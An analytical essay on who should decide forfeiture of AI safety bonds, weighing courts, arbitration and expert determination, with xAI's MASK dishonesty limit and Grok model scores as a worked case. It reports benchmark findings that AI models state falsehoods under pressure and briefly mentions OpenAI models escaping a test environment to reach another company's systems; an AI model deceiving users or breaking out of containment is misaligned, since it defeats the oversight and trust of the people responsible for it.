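# Arbitration and expert determination as forums for deciding when an AI safety bond is forfeited

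## What is an AI safety bond, and why does someone have to judge the breach?

An AI safety bond is money that an AI developer stands to lose if it breaks a stated safety commitment. The commitment might be to test a model before release, or to withhold it if it scores badly. The idea comes from older bonds in industries such as construction and mining. Builders post bonds that pay out if they leave work unfinished, and mining companies post them to cover the cost of restoring the land. AI developers already publish safety commitments, and a bond would set in advance how much they lose by breaking one.

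Several writers have proposed bonds for AI, but no developer appears to have posted one that specifies who decides on forfeiture, meaning the loss of all or part of the money after a finding of breach. Most of the evidence on who should decide therefore comes from other fields, mainly construction and commercial contracts, and only partly applies to AI.

### The parts of a bond

In the simplest arrangement, a developer signs an agreement with a beneficiary, the person or body entitled to claim that a breach occurred. The agreement states the commitment and how long it lasts, say two years. The developer then pays a sum to a neutral third party, often a bank, which holds it in escrow and may release it only when the conditions in the agreement are met. If two years pass without a claim, the money goes back to the developer. If the beneficiary believes the developer has broken the commitment,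 it sends a claim with its evidence. Unless the developer concedes, someone has to decide whether it broke the commitment. The holder then pays out according to the concession or the decision.

The bank holding the money will not want to judge the breach. It has no way of knowing whether a model is dishonest, and escrow agreements usually don't require it to decide. It pays when both sides jointly instruct it to, or when a third party named in the agreement decides that it should, and otherwise it keeps holding the money. If the agreement names no third party, a contested fund stays frozen until a court rules.

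A developer can post a bond in cash or have a bank or an insurer promise to pay in its place, which leaves the developer's cash free for other uses. The promise still works as a safety bond if the bank or insurer can recover the payment from the developer afterwards, but otherwise it is insurance for the developer.

The beneficiary of an AI safety bond is hard to identify. A builder's bond protects the client who paid for the building, but a promise not to release a deceptive model protects more or less everyone, and they cannot all sign the contract. The agreement therefore has to name someone to act for them, perhaps a regulator or a charity set up for the purpose. The breach will be judged only if that body brings a claim.

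### Who could decide

By default, a court decides whether the bond is forfeited. The state appoints and pays the judge, hearings and judgments are normally public, and the loser can usually appeal. A court with jurisdiction can hear the case without the defendant's consent. However, the case may take years, and the judge may have no experience with AI benchmarks.

Arbitration is a private process in which arbitrators decide a dispute much as a judge would. The parties agree to it, usually in a clause they signed before any dispute arose, and they choose the arbitrators or let an institution choose them. The arbitrators hear evidence and argument from both sides, then make an award that courts can enforce under statute and treaty. The loser normally cannot appeal merely because the arbitrators got the facts wrong.

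In expert determination, the parties give an agreed question to a specialist, who answers it as an expert and not as an arbitrator. The standard example is an accountant who sets the price of a company's shares. The expert can make her own investigations and doesn't need to hold a trial-like hearing. Her answer binds the parties because they agreed in their contract that it would.

In the construction industry, adjudication gives up finality to get a faster decision. The parties must obey the adjudicator's decision at once, but either can later reopen the whole matter in full arbitration.

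A dispute board is a panel that the parties often appoint when the contract starts. On a large building project, its members visit the site and read the progress reports, so they already know the work when they have to decide a dispute. A board for an AI bond could follow a developer's testing in the same way.

### What existing proposals say about the decision-maker

In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose a security modelled on catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass hurricane and earthquake losses on to investors. Investors' principal sits in escrow. If a "payout event" occurs, some or all of the principal compensates victims; otherwise the investors get it back with a return. *AI Risk Bonds* leaves the definition of the event to the developer that issues the bond, on the grounds that no outsider could list in advance the ways an AI system might go wrong.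 Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management and proposed trigger, and the proposal relies on investors to police the drafting by demanding a higher yield where the terms are weak.

Their own model gives some reason to doubt this. An investor chooses between a safe asset with gross return $r$ and the bond, which returns $R$ unless the event occurs and nothing if it does. If $p$ is the probability that investors give to the event, and $a$ measures their dislike of risk, the two choices are equally attractive when

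$$(1-p)(1-e^{-aR}) = 1-e^{-ar}.$$

A narrower definition of the event lowers $p$, and with it the return that investors require. Vague wording might still cost the issuer something, since investors dislike uncertainty. But investors have little reason to object to a trigger so narrow that it almost never fires, because it makes them less likely to lose their money.

Papyshev and colleagues also do not name anyone to rule that the event has occurred. The auditors assign ratings, and the money is then supposed to reach victims without long litigation. Yet it is hardly self-evident when the sample events have occurred. One is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but violates the spirit, so someone has to decide what the spirit was. Another is sustained hallucination, which is confidently wrong output in contexts where accuracy matters, and someone has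 to decide whether accuracy mattered in the context at hand.

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil come closer to the problem in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which applies the catastrophe-bond model to large AI disasters. (Reti runs an AI risk quantification startup, according to his AI Frontiers profile, so he has a commercial interest in such a market.) They consider paying out when a court awards damages, which is likely to be accurate but slow. Paying out on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, would be faster, but only if someone can specify which events reliably indicate a catastrophe. A third option they consider is a trigger based on total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments over whose model caused what but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful.

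Their most practical near-term design is a hybrid. The funds go into escrow when a specified technical failure is detected, and are paid out once a court has confirmed liability. The judge is therefore an ordinary court, though Reti and Weil leave open who certifies the detection. The court would also be deciding liability for damages, which generally requires a victim and a loss, whereas a safety bond raises the question of whether the developer broke a promise. A developer can break a promise to test a model, or to hold one back, without having hurt anybody yet.

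In both designs, investors lose the principal if a disaster occurs. In AI Frontiers' illustrative pricing, with an expected annual loss of 2%, the developer would pay investors 10% to 14% of the sum covered each year, or $10 million to $14 million on a $100 million bond. That payment would rise if the developer scored badly on an independent safety index, which is a real incentive, but the investors would still bear the $100 million loss. A forfeitable safety bond puts that loss on the developer.

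It also changes who contests the claim. A developer facing lawsuits would want its catastrophe bond to pay out, and the investors would resist, whereas with a safety bond the developer itself would resist. Experience with catastrophe bonds is therefore a poor guide to how hard an AI company would contest a forfeiture, or how much it would care about who decides.

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard for paid work by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a customer's behalf. The customer's fee stays in escrow until the work passes an evaluation. If the agent will handle the customer's funds, the service provider must first post its own collateral, which brings the arrangement closer to a safety bond because the provider has something to lose. But the standard covers single jobs, where the two sides can at least describe what finished work looks like, and promises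 about a model's safety are seldom that easy to define.

### A promise that could have been bonded

In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, publicly promised to release a model only if its rate of lying was below a set limit. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the criterion for deployment as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model.

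*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. A tester gives the model a prompt that creates a reason to state a falsehood, then asks about the same fact several times without the pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a would-be visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A second AI model reads the replies and identifies what each one asserts. If the answers given without pressure are consistent and the reply under pressure contradicts them, that reply counts as a lie. Evasions do not count as lies but stay in the total, so a model can stay within a 50% limit on lies while being honest less than half the time. None of the leading models charted in the paper was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

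Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The model card does not contain that claim or mention the limit. xAI wrote there that it had built the model for agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs itself, and did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. For that reason, it said, the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". This is an argument about risk, and a judge would have to decide whether it is also an argument about the scope of the promise.

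Suppose xAI had placed $20 million in escrow to back its promise about MASK, with a safety charity as beneficiary, and that the charity read the model card and claimed the money. Someone would have to decide what the test had measured and what the promise covered.

xAI would have little room to dispute the measurement. It ran the test itself, on the final release version, and published the score. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated reading of the answers 86.4% of the time. Even if the same error rate applied here and every error misread an innocent answer as a lie, the true figure would still be 58.3%. xAI would have a better objection to the test's setting, which left out the surrounding software through which programmers normally use the model. But xAI also offered the model through the plain programming interface it had used for the test,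 and acknowledged that customers could use it there for general chat.

Other Grok models would have been harder to judge. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 43%, which a standing instruction had lowered. The model in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), released the following month, had a rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, and customers could use it either way. When xAI added an instruction to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. Two of that model's four scores are above the limit and two are below it, and at 47% the error in the automated reading alone could change the result. Which score counts is partly a technical question and partly a question of what "system" means in the promise, so the two questions cannot always be separated cleanly.

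The test and its reported results have also changed. The 27% in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) comes from a modified version of MASK, and xAI corrected the MASK results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the card's original date. A bond that specified only "on MASK" would leave the decision-maker to choose the version, the settings and the date.

Running the test again cannot settle what the promise covered. The watchdog blog AI Lab Watch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit was "not conditional on capabilities or use case", and the sentence setting the limit contains no exception for coding models. Elsewhere in the framework, however, xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds, and that for a particular "modality and/or type of release" the expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. xAI's lawyers would argue that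 a coding model is such a type of release. The charity's lawyers would reply that the framework's example is a release to certain trusted parties, and that xAI never invoked the exception when it published the score.

The charity seems to have the stronger argument, but xAI could reply that by writing "may utilize" it described a practice and promised nothing. A bond agreement would have to turn that description into an obligation before anyone could judge a breach. AI Lab Watch also complains that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophically misaligned AI. It may well be right, but that is a reason to attach the bond to a different promise, and the decision-maker would have to apply the existing promise as written.

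The agreement would also have to specify which version of the framework applies. The December 2025 successor, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), kept both the limit and the exception. The version that xAI (2026) brought into effect on 30 June 2026 has no MASK limit and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". If the bond had referred to the framework as amended from time to time, xAI could have ended its exposure by amending the framework.

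OpenAI, like xAI, has faced a dispute over scope. When it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. Gallagher reads the company's safety framework as calling for safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics found the wording unambiguous. Gallagher writes that "no independent body exists to resolve disputes like this before a model ships."

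## How would an arbitral tribunal decide a forfeiture claim?

If xAI and the charity had put an arbitration clause in their $20 million bond, the arbitrators would have only the powers that the law, the clause and the rules it adopts give them. The parties should write a good clause before anyone has broken the promise, because afterwards the developer has little reason to agree to anything that would speed up its loss.

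### From the clause to the tribunal

The arbitration clause states which disputes go to arbitration, which institution runs the case, and where the arbitration has its seat. In its rules for AI disputes, JAMS (2024), an American provider of arbitrators and mediators, offers a model clause that covers any dispute "arising out of or relating to" the agreement, including disputes about whether the clause applies. A bond needs a clause this broad because, if it covered only whether a score exceeded the limit, xAI could argue in court that the arbitrators had no power to decide whether the promise extended to coding models. The escrow agreement should also require the bank to pay according to the award, since arbitrators cannot normally give orders to someone who never agreed to arbitrate.

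The seat determines which country's law governs the arbitration and which courts can set the award aside. Hearings can be held elsewhere or by video. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), one of the largest arbitral institutions, took on 881 new cases under its arbitration rules in 2025. The most common seats that year were in France, the United Kingdom and the United States (ICC, 2026). The parties usually agree on the seat, and ICC had to choose it in only 10% of cases.

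To start a case, the charity files a request that sets out the facts, the claim and the remedy it wants. Under the JAMS rules, xAI would then have 14 days to respond. The charity should choose its claims carefully, because adding one later may be difficult. ICC's new rules, in force since June 2026, require the tribunal to hold a first case management conference within 30 days of receiving the file, and Homburger's *Revised ICC Arbitration Rules* notes that this conference is now the cut-off for new claims. At JAMS, a party needs the arbitrator's approval to add a claim once the arbitrator is appointed. A beneficiary that files based on a published model card, and later finds in the developer's documents that the developer also skipped a different test, may have to start a second case.

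The tribunal has one or three arbitrators. In 2025, ICC sent 58% of cases to three arbitrators and 42% to one. When the parties have not agreed on a number, ICC normally appoints one arbitrator for disputes under $15 million and three for disputes over $30 million. A $20 million bond falls between these thresholds, so the arbitration clause should specify the number. With three arbitrators, each side typically nominates one. JAMS uses one arbitrator unless the parties agree otherwise. If the parties cannot agree on who it should be, JAMS sends them at least five names. Each side may strike two and rank the rest, and JAMS appoints the candidate with the best combined ranking.

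Arbitrators must disclose connections that might cast doubt on their independence, and 41% of those who took up ICC cases in 2025 had disclosed something beforehand. A party that objects after the appointment has to bring a formal challenge. Parties brought 38 challenges at ICC that year, and two succeeded. Most of the challenges may have been weak, or ICC may be hard to persuade; the figures don't show which. Either way, a beneficiary with doubts about an arbitrator should raise them before the appointment.

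### Getting at the evidence

Both sides then exchange documents, witness statements and expert reports. JAMS requires an initial exchange of relevant documents within 21 days of the pleadings. It restricts later requests to narrow categories. Each side may question one witness under oath before the hearing (a deposition), unless the arbitrator permits more.

Restrictions like these save money in an ordinary contract dispute, where each side has its own records of what happened, but in a dispute over a safety bond the developer holds nearly all the evidence. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents*, a commentary on an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems, observes that only a handful of engineers fully understand such events, and that the company best placed to explain its own decisions has every incentive to describe them favourably. The commentary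 recommends mediation, but a tribunal would face the same difficulty, and one deposition would do little to solve it.

The most distinctive provision in the JAMS rules covers inspection of the AI system. The developer sets up a secure environment where one or more experts can examine its model, software or training data, but they may not take anything out. If both parties ask, the arbitrator designates the experts, looking first to a JAMS list. These experts answer the arbitrator's questions in a written report and can testify at the hearing. The parties split the cost equally, although the arbitrator can shift it to one side in the award.

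This largely answers the worry that no developer would give an outsider access to its model, but the rule still has gaps for a safety bond. The developer builds the environment, and the rule does not entitle the expert to enough computing power to rerun a benchmark, or to proof that the model on the machine is the one customers received. The arbitrator is also required to designate an expert only if both sides request one, so a developer that prefers each side to hire its own experts can refuse to join the request. JAMS lets the parties replace most of its procedures by agreement, so the bond could close these gaps by letting either side ask for an arbitrator-designated expert and requiring the developer to keep a frozen copy of every model the promise covers.

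A protective order applies automatically unless the parties agree on a different one. Practical Law's *JAMS AI Arbitration Rules and Protective Order* describes its two levels. The parties and their staff may see material marked confidential, but material marked highly confidential, such as trade secrets, is off limits to them and goes to their lawyers. Everyone must return or destroy the protected material within seven days of the end of the case. The charity's trustees might therefore have to decide whether to settle without seeing the test logs on which their claim depends. (Whether the public should see anything is a separate problem.)

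### Technical help for a tribunal of lawyers

Most often, each side hires its own expert and the tribunal hears both. Cross-examination is good at exposing an expert who has overstated a result. It helps less when two competent experts disagree about how to score a model's evasive answer, because the lawyers on the tribunal must then decide a point that neither side's questioning has clarified.

The tribunal can instead appoint its own expert to give a written opinion on an issue in the case. For Grok 4 Fast, whose score with reasoning fell just inside the limit, the expert could rerun MASK, check a sample of the automated readings by hand and report how likely the true rate was to be above the limit. The tribunal would still decide, but would need a good reason to depart from the expert's opinion.

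The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model rules for international business, has proposed a Model Clause on Technical Advisers (UNCITRAL, 2024). It lets a tribunal appoint an independent adviser to explain the technical matters in the parties' evidence throughout the proceedings. The adviser gives no opinion on the issues the tribunal must decide. The tribunal first consults the parties on what expertise it needs and what the adviser will do, and they can object to the person's qualifications or impartiality. The tribunal may talk to the adviser without the parties present, but it must give them a reasonable chance to comment on the explanations, for example by sending them a summary.

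An adviser could help three lawyers by explaining how MASK extracts a model's beliefs and why an evasion does not count as a lie. The adviser would find it harder to explain without giving an opinion if the tribunal asked whether a modified version of MASK was still MASK. UNCITRAL wants advisers to rely on generally accepted standards in their field, and tests of AI honesty are too new to have many. An adviser who explained that researchers regard the two versions as interchangeable would come close to deciding the case, so the right to comment matters most on such questions.

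The parties can also put a specialist on the tribunal. Under its AI rules, JAMS aims to propose only arbitrators it has approved for technical disputes. But a specialist arbitrator persuades her colleagues partly in private deliberations, where the parties cannot hear or correct her, whereas they can question an expert witness openly. Still, she can tell when an expert is bluffing, which a tribunal with no technical training may not be able to do. The bond could name her in advance. In its notes on fast arbitration, UNCITRAL (2024) says that this saves time but warns that the person may have acquired a conflict of interest or become unavailable by the time a dispute arises. The risk seems high in AI, where people who know the tests well often move between developers and the organisations that evaluate them.

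How much of this help a tribunal needs depends on the claim. The dispute over Grok Code Fast 1 would have been mainly about what xAI's promise meant, which lawyers are well equipped to decide.

### Hearing, award and review by the courts

The hearing resembles a trial with looser rules of evidence. At JAMS, the arbitrator can hold it by video, or the parties can skip it and rely on documents. A developer cannot block the case by staying away, but the beneficiary must still prove its claim. ICC's 2026 rules also let a tribunal throw out claims or defences early if they are manifestly without merit, according to the law firm Troutman. If xAI had disputed a score that it measured and published itself, the charity might have had that defence thrown out early. The point about coding models is at least arguable, so it would have gone to a full decision.

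JAMS arbitrators have 30 days from the close of the hearing to make an award, with brief written reasons unless the parties have agreed to do without them. In ICC arbitrations, the ICC Court, which administers the cases but does not decide them, reviews every draft award. It can require changes of form, but on substance it can only draw points to the arbitrators' attention. In 2025 it approved 607 drafts, all but 12 of them with points for the arbitrators to consider, and sent another 67 back for more work. This review should catch missing reasons and faulty orders but is much less likely to catch a misreading of a benchmark.

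The courts at the seat will not usually catch it either. Many countries have adopted UNCITRAL's Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which lets a court set an award aside only on a short list of grounds:

- a party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid;
- a party did not get proper notice or could not present its case;
- the tribunal decided something that the parties had not submitted to it;
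- the parties had agreed on a different tribunal or procedure;
- the law of the seat does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or the award conflicts with public policy.

American federal law also has a short list, which includes fraud, evident partiality, refusal to hear material evidence, and arbitrators exceeding their powers. It is not enough in either system that the tribunal got the facts wrong or read the contract differently than the court would have.

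This mostly helps the charity, since xAI could not reargue the scope of its promise in court. But the tribunal's decision would usually stand even if it badly misunderstood the test, whichever side that favoured. A losing developer's lawyers would look for a flaw in the procedure, and the use of technical help creates several possibilities. They might show that the tribunal relied on an adviser's explanation without passing it on to the parties, or that it gave their expert no time to answer a new analysis. A careful tribunal can avoid both problems, though doing so takes time. Parties who worry more about a wrong answer can adopt JAMS's optional appeal procedure, which requires everyone's written agreement and lengthens the case further.

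### Duration and cost

ICC cases that ended in a final award in 2025 took 27 months on average, with a median of 23, including any time when the parties had suspended them. *Facts and Figures* (2024), from the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), gives a median of 20 months for 616 cases that reached a final award between January 2017 and May 2024. Cases over $100 million took almost three years. The median LCIA dispute was worth $4.6 million, so a $20 million claim might well take longer than the 20-month median.

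In the LCIA figures, tribunals took about four months from the parties' last submissions to the award, and this hardly varied with the size of the claim. LCIA concludes that the parties cause most of the extra delay in large cases. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures support it. A bond agreement could therefore probably save a good deal of time by limiting how many rounds of argument each side gets.

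Neither set of figures includes disputes that settled. In 2025, parties withdrew 346 ICC cases before a final award, 53% of them before ICC had appointed a tribunal. A developer that expected to lose might also give up early, so the medians apply to claims contested through to a final award.

The median LCIA case cost $117,653 in fees for the arbitrators and the institution, about 0.6% of a $20 million bond. Lawyers and expert witnesses are extra and usually cost the parties far more. In more than half of the cases that lasted longer than two years, the arbitrators and the institution alone cost over $300,000.

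A large AI developer could easily afford such sums, but they could deter a charity. Each side normally pays its share of the fees in advance. If one side doesn't pay, the institution may ask the other to cover the difference, and JAMS can suspend or end the case if nobody does. Nonpayment accounted for 11% of withdrawals at the ICC. The bond agreement could address this by setting aside money for the beneficiary's costs at the start, on top of the sum at stake.

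### Faster tracks

The ICC appoints a sole arbitrator by default under its expedited procedure and expects an award within six months of the first case management conference. The procedure applies automatically to disputes of up to $4 million under agreements made since June 2026, and parties to larger disputes can opt in. Of the 130 final awards under this procedure in 2025, 84 were issued on or around the six-month limit, and 37 were more than a month late.

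That is a respectable record, but it comes from simpler disputes than one over a benchmark. Mondaq's *A Faster Path to Resolution* summarises ICC's review of the expedited cases from 2017 to 2024. Of the 461 that reached a final award, only 26 involved expert evidence, and 96 had a document production phase. Setting up the tribunal took about three months on average, so even an award made on time would come about nine months after the claim.

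UNCITRAL's Model Clause on Highly Expedited Arbitration sets much shorter deadlines. Once one side has proposed an arbitrator, the parties have seven days to agree. If they fail, either can ask the appointing authority named in the clause to choose. The arbitrator consults the parties within another seven days and makes the award within 45 days of the tribunal's formation, which can be extended to a total of 90. These time limits are suggestions that the parties can change. UNCITRAL published the clause with three others and invites parties to combine them (UNCITRAL, 2024), so a bond could pair the 45-day timetable with a technical adviser.

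UNCITRAL warns that the procedure "might not be suitable for cases with complex legal or technical issues" that need extensive evidence. It adds that a dispute may turn out to be more complicated than the parties expected when they signed. A developer that wanted more time could ask the arbitrator to return to the slower rules, which the clause permits in exceptional circumstances.

The clause offers two versions of the 90-day limit. One lets the arbitrator seek a further extension in exceptional circumstances, and the other makes 90 days final. Under the second, an award made on day 91 would breach the parties' agreement, and UNCITRAL cautions that a court might set it aside or refuse to enforce it. A developer that expected to lose would then gain from delay, so the version that allows an extension is safer for the beneficiary. An award with reasons is also safer, since some courts will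 not uphold an award without them.

ICC has offered a comparable track since June 2026. Under ICC's *Highly Expedited Arbitration Provisions*, all parties must opt in, and the charity would have to file its whole case at the outset. xAI would have 30 days to file its full defence. A sole arbitrator must make the award within three months of the first conference, and can refuse document requests and decide without a hearing. The process would take perhaps four or five months from claim to award if there were no delays. In an article introducing the provisions, ICC (2026) recommends them for less complex disputes, or for a distinct part of a larger dispute, and gives technology disputes as an example. The provisions are too new to have much of a track record.

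### Is arbitration too slow for AI?

Developers replace their models within months, so an arbitration at ordinary speed would produce an award about a model that nobody uses any more. This is the obvious objection to arbitration. If the charity had filed an ICC claim over Grok Code Fast 1 in September 2025, a case of median length would have ended with an award in August 2027. xAI had already dropped the MASK limit from its framework by the end of June 2026.

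It is less clear that this defeats the purpose of the bond. Forfeiture is a penalty for something that has already happened, and a penalty can deter even if it arrives late, as long as it is likely to arrive. Suppose the developer had kept the $20 million and could earn 5% a year on it. Losing the money after 23 months would be equivalent to losing

$$\frac{\$20\ \text{million}}{1.05^{23/12}} \approx \$18.2\ \text{million}$$

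at the start, so the delay would weaken the penalty by about 9%. With the money in escrow it would weaken it less, because the developer has already given up the use of the cash.

Delay does more damage to the evidence, because engineers leave and the developer may retire the model or change it without announcing it. Before the tribunal exists, the beneficiary could ask ICC or JAMS to appoint an emergency arbitrator, who could order the developer to preserve a copy of the model. ICC aims for such decisions within 15 days, but in 2025 its emergency arbitrators rejected 15 of the 25 requests they ruled on. It would be cheaper and more certain for the bond to require the developer to keep frozen copies.

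The objection is strongest if the beneficiary wants to stop a release. Arbitrators can order interim measures, but at JAMS a party seeking emergency relief must show that it faces immediate loss or damage, and a charity acting for the public would struggle to show any loss of its own. An award made two years later would come too late to recall the model. Slow arbitration also leaves the meaning of the promise unsettled while the developer releases its next few models under it.

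The fast tracks could address this last problem when the developer has published a failing result and the parties disagree only about what the promise covers. The dispute over Grok Code Fast 1 was largely of that kind, and an arbitrator could probably have decided it on documents within 90 days. A claim over Grok 4 Fast would have required expert evidence on the measurement as well as argument about which score counted. JAMS allows up to 105 days from the preliminary conference just to exchange expert evidence, which is longer than UNCITRAL's whole timetable, including its extension.

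## How does binding expert determination work, and when can it be challenged?

An arbitral tribunal deciding a claim over Grok 4 Fast would probably have to hire a specialist to rerun the test, then decide whether to accept the results. In expert determination, there is no tribunal, and the specialist's decision is binding. Companies use it to value shares and, as Haynes Boone's *You do the maths* (2026) notes, to decide whether goods meet a specification or performance criteria. This second use is about the closest ordinary commerce comes to deciding whether a model passed a benchmark.

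The expert's power comes from the contract alone. England, for example, has a statute on arbitration but no general one on expert determination. This keeps the process quick and informal, but it also gives a losing developer an obvious way to challenge the decision, by arguing that the expert answered a question the parties had not agreed to submit.

### From the question to the answer

The partnership agreement in *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011), an English Court of Appeal case, set out a fairly typical procedure for expert determination. Any affected partner could refer a dispute over the division of profits to an accountant who was a partner in an international accounting firm. If the two sides could not agree on an accountant within seven days, the president of the accountants' professional institute would choose one. Each side had to supply the information the accountant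 reasonably required, and they split his fees equally unless he directed otherwise.

AI evaluation has no institute of that standing, so a bond would have to name another appointing authority. The bond should also attach the expert's terms of engagement, because a developer could otherwise delay by haggling over them. English law limits this haggling. *Avoiding expert disputes* (Freedman and Harris, 2012) discusses Cream Holdings v Davenport, in which the Court of Appeal held that a party has to accept terms that are reasonable and consistent with the contract.

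In company sales, each side commonly sends the accountant an opening submission and a rebuttal, with documents, and he decides without a hearing. If the contract doesn't set a procedure, the expert chooses her own and need not invite submissions. She can run tests, ask for records and question engineers. On an AI bond, she might spend days with the developer's staff getting the benchmark to work, with nobody from the charity present. Freedman and Harris warn about one-sided communications, and the bond could require her to copy both sides into her correspondence and keep a record of those sessions.

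The expert's answer may be a single figure. She has to give reasons only if the contract or the governing law requires them, and an answer without reasons is harder to challenge. Lord Neuberger pointed out in Barclays that if nobody can tell how an expert decided a legal point, there is no basis for challenging her on it. CMS Law-Now's *The Court's power to review expert determinations* (2008) describes a surveyor who had to decide whether the minerals under a piece of land were "economically recoverable". He explained his approach when the parties asked about it, and the dispute ended up in the Court of Appeal. A bond should still require reasons, because a company that loses $20 million will want to know why, and so will everyone its promise was meant to protect.

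### How an expert differs from an arbitrator

An arbitrator must give each side a fair chance to present its case and decide on the evidence and arguments they submit. An expert generally has no such duty. She may rely on her own knowledge and decide on a point that neither side raised, which could get an arbitrator's award set aside. The Court of Appeal remarked in Barclays that the kind of procedural unfairness that matters in arbitration rarely gives grounds for challenging an expert's decision.

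Common-law countries do not generally require an expert to be impartial, though some civil-law countries do. An AI bond should therefore require the expert to be independent of both sides and to let each side comment on a draft decision. But every protection the parties borrow from arbitration slows the process and makes a court more likely to treat it as arbitration.

An expert can be liable to the parties for careless work, as an accountant or surveyor would be, whereas many legal systems protect arbitrators from such lawsuits because they act like judges. Experts can exclude this liability by contract. In a 2026 dispute over West Ham United's stadium, the expert's terms excluded liability for any act or omission in connection with his decision. An AI researcher on a university salary would be unwise to rule on a $20 million bond without a similar term.

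An expert's decision is not an arbitral award, so the winner generally cannot enforce it abroad under the New York Convention and may first have to sue for breach of contract.

### Why the label may not settle the matter

Many contracts state that the decision-maker acts "as an expert and not as an arbitrator", and courts give weight to the phrase. Stradley Ronon's *Expertly avoiding arbitration pitfalls in M&A* describes Pazos v AdaptHealth, in which a Delaware court refused to apply federal arbitration law to an accountant's decision under such a clause. But the phrase does not specify how much the expert may decide, and drafters often contradict it elsewhere in the contract.

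Delaware's courts, which hear many disputes over company sales, have developed the most detailed test for distinguishing expert determination from arbitration. It goes back to Penton v Informa, a 2018 case about a merger agreement that called for an expert determination. According to Clifford Chance's *Purchase price adjustment dispute* (2018), the judge ruled that the court had to decide whether outside evidence about the agreement's meaning was admissible, and then found that the agreement excluded it. He drew on a report by a New York City Bar committee, which distinguished the two processes by how much authority the parties give the decision-maker. An arbitrator can decide every issue of fact and law needed to resolve a claim and can order a remedy, while an expert normally decides one disputed fact within her field. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Terrell v. Kiromic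 Biopharma, Inc* (2023).

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied it again in August 2026, in *Georgia Security Solutions, LLC v. NewCBN, LLC* (2026). The seller of a video monitoring business could receive up to $6 million more if recurring revenue exceeded $2.6 million. The buyer reported about $2.4 million. The contract sent disputes to an independent accountant and "deemed" his decision to be an arbitration award. The judge nevertheless found that the contract called for an expert determination, because the parties had chosen an accountant, named no arbitral institution or rules, provided for no hearing, and limited him to figures between their own.

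The accountant could therefore measure the revenue and apply accounting standards. The court kept the other questions, including which months counted and whether the buyer had broken its promises about how it would run the business. If a Delaware judge read an AI bond the same way, the expert would measure the dishonesty rate and the court would decide whether the promise covered coding models. Expert determination would then have done little to resolve the dispute over Grok Code Fast 1, because xAI had already published the rate.

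A party can also be held to arbitration under a clause that may have called only for expert determination. The merger agreement in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* (2026) called an accounting firm the "Arbitrator", and the sellers' lawyer told the trial court that nobody disputed the agreement to arbitrate. On appeal the sellers argued that the clause called only for an expert determination, but the Delaware Supreme Court held them to their lawyer's statement. The accountant was therefore entitled to rule on whether the buyer had acted in bad faith. He did so after a one-day hearing without witnesses, and the sellers received nothing out of a possible $30 million. *Delaware Supreme Court Guidance on ADR Provisions to Resolve Earnout Disputes* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) suggests that the court would have accepted the sellers' reading of the clause if their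 lawyer had not made that statement.

Both cases were slow. The Stillfront contract gave the accountant 30 days, but he took about 16 months from his appointment. In Georgia Security, the seller asked for the accountant in June 2024, and by August 2026 the court had settled only who would decide which issues. Those 26 months are longer than the median ICC arbitration, though the seller caused some of the delay by waiting more than a year to sue.

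The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), which advises on such sales, recommends that the contract state which terms the accountant may interpret, what remedies he may grant, who decides whether a dispute falls within his authority, and whether he is an expert or an arbitrator. An AI bond needs the same four statements, though the cases show that a court may not accept all of them.

### Grounds of challenge

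A mistake alone is not usually enough to overturn an expert's binding determination. In Campbell v Edwards, a 1970s English case about the price of a property, Lord Denning said that parties who agree on a valuer are bound by his honest valuation even if he gets it wrong.

The losing party's most useful ground for challenge is that the expert departed from her instructions. The usual example is an accountant who values shares in the wrong company, but *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001) is a better guide to AI benchmarks. A contract for the sale of gasoil specified a test for the cargo, and the inspector used a different, more accurate one. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter records that it was also the customary test at the place of loading. The English Court of Appeal held that the parties were entitled to the test they had specified, so the inspector's result did not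 bind them.

CMS Law-Now's *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) describes a dispute over the shares that several companies held in an oil field. The expert had mapped the seabed with different software from the package the parties had agreed on, and the judge found that his decision did not bind Enterprise.

A researcher who reran MASK could easily do the same. She might prefer the modified version because it fixes a known fault, or run the test with her own software. Good researchers are perhaps more likely to try to improve the agreed test than to make any other error. If she used a better version, the loser could have her decision set aside even if she read every answer correctly, whereas misreading some answers on the agreed version would be a mistake and her decision would stand. The departure must be material. According to CMS's *Expert Determination*, an English court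 establishes what the parties asked for, then whether the expert did something else, and then whether the difference mattered.

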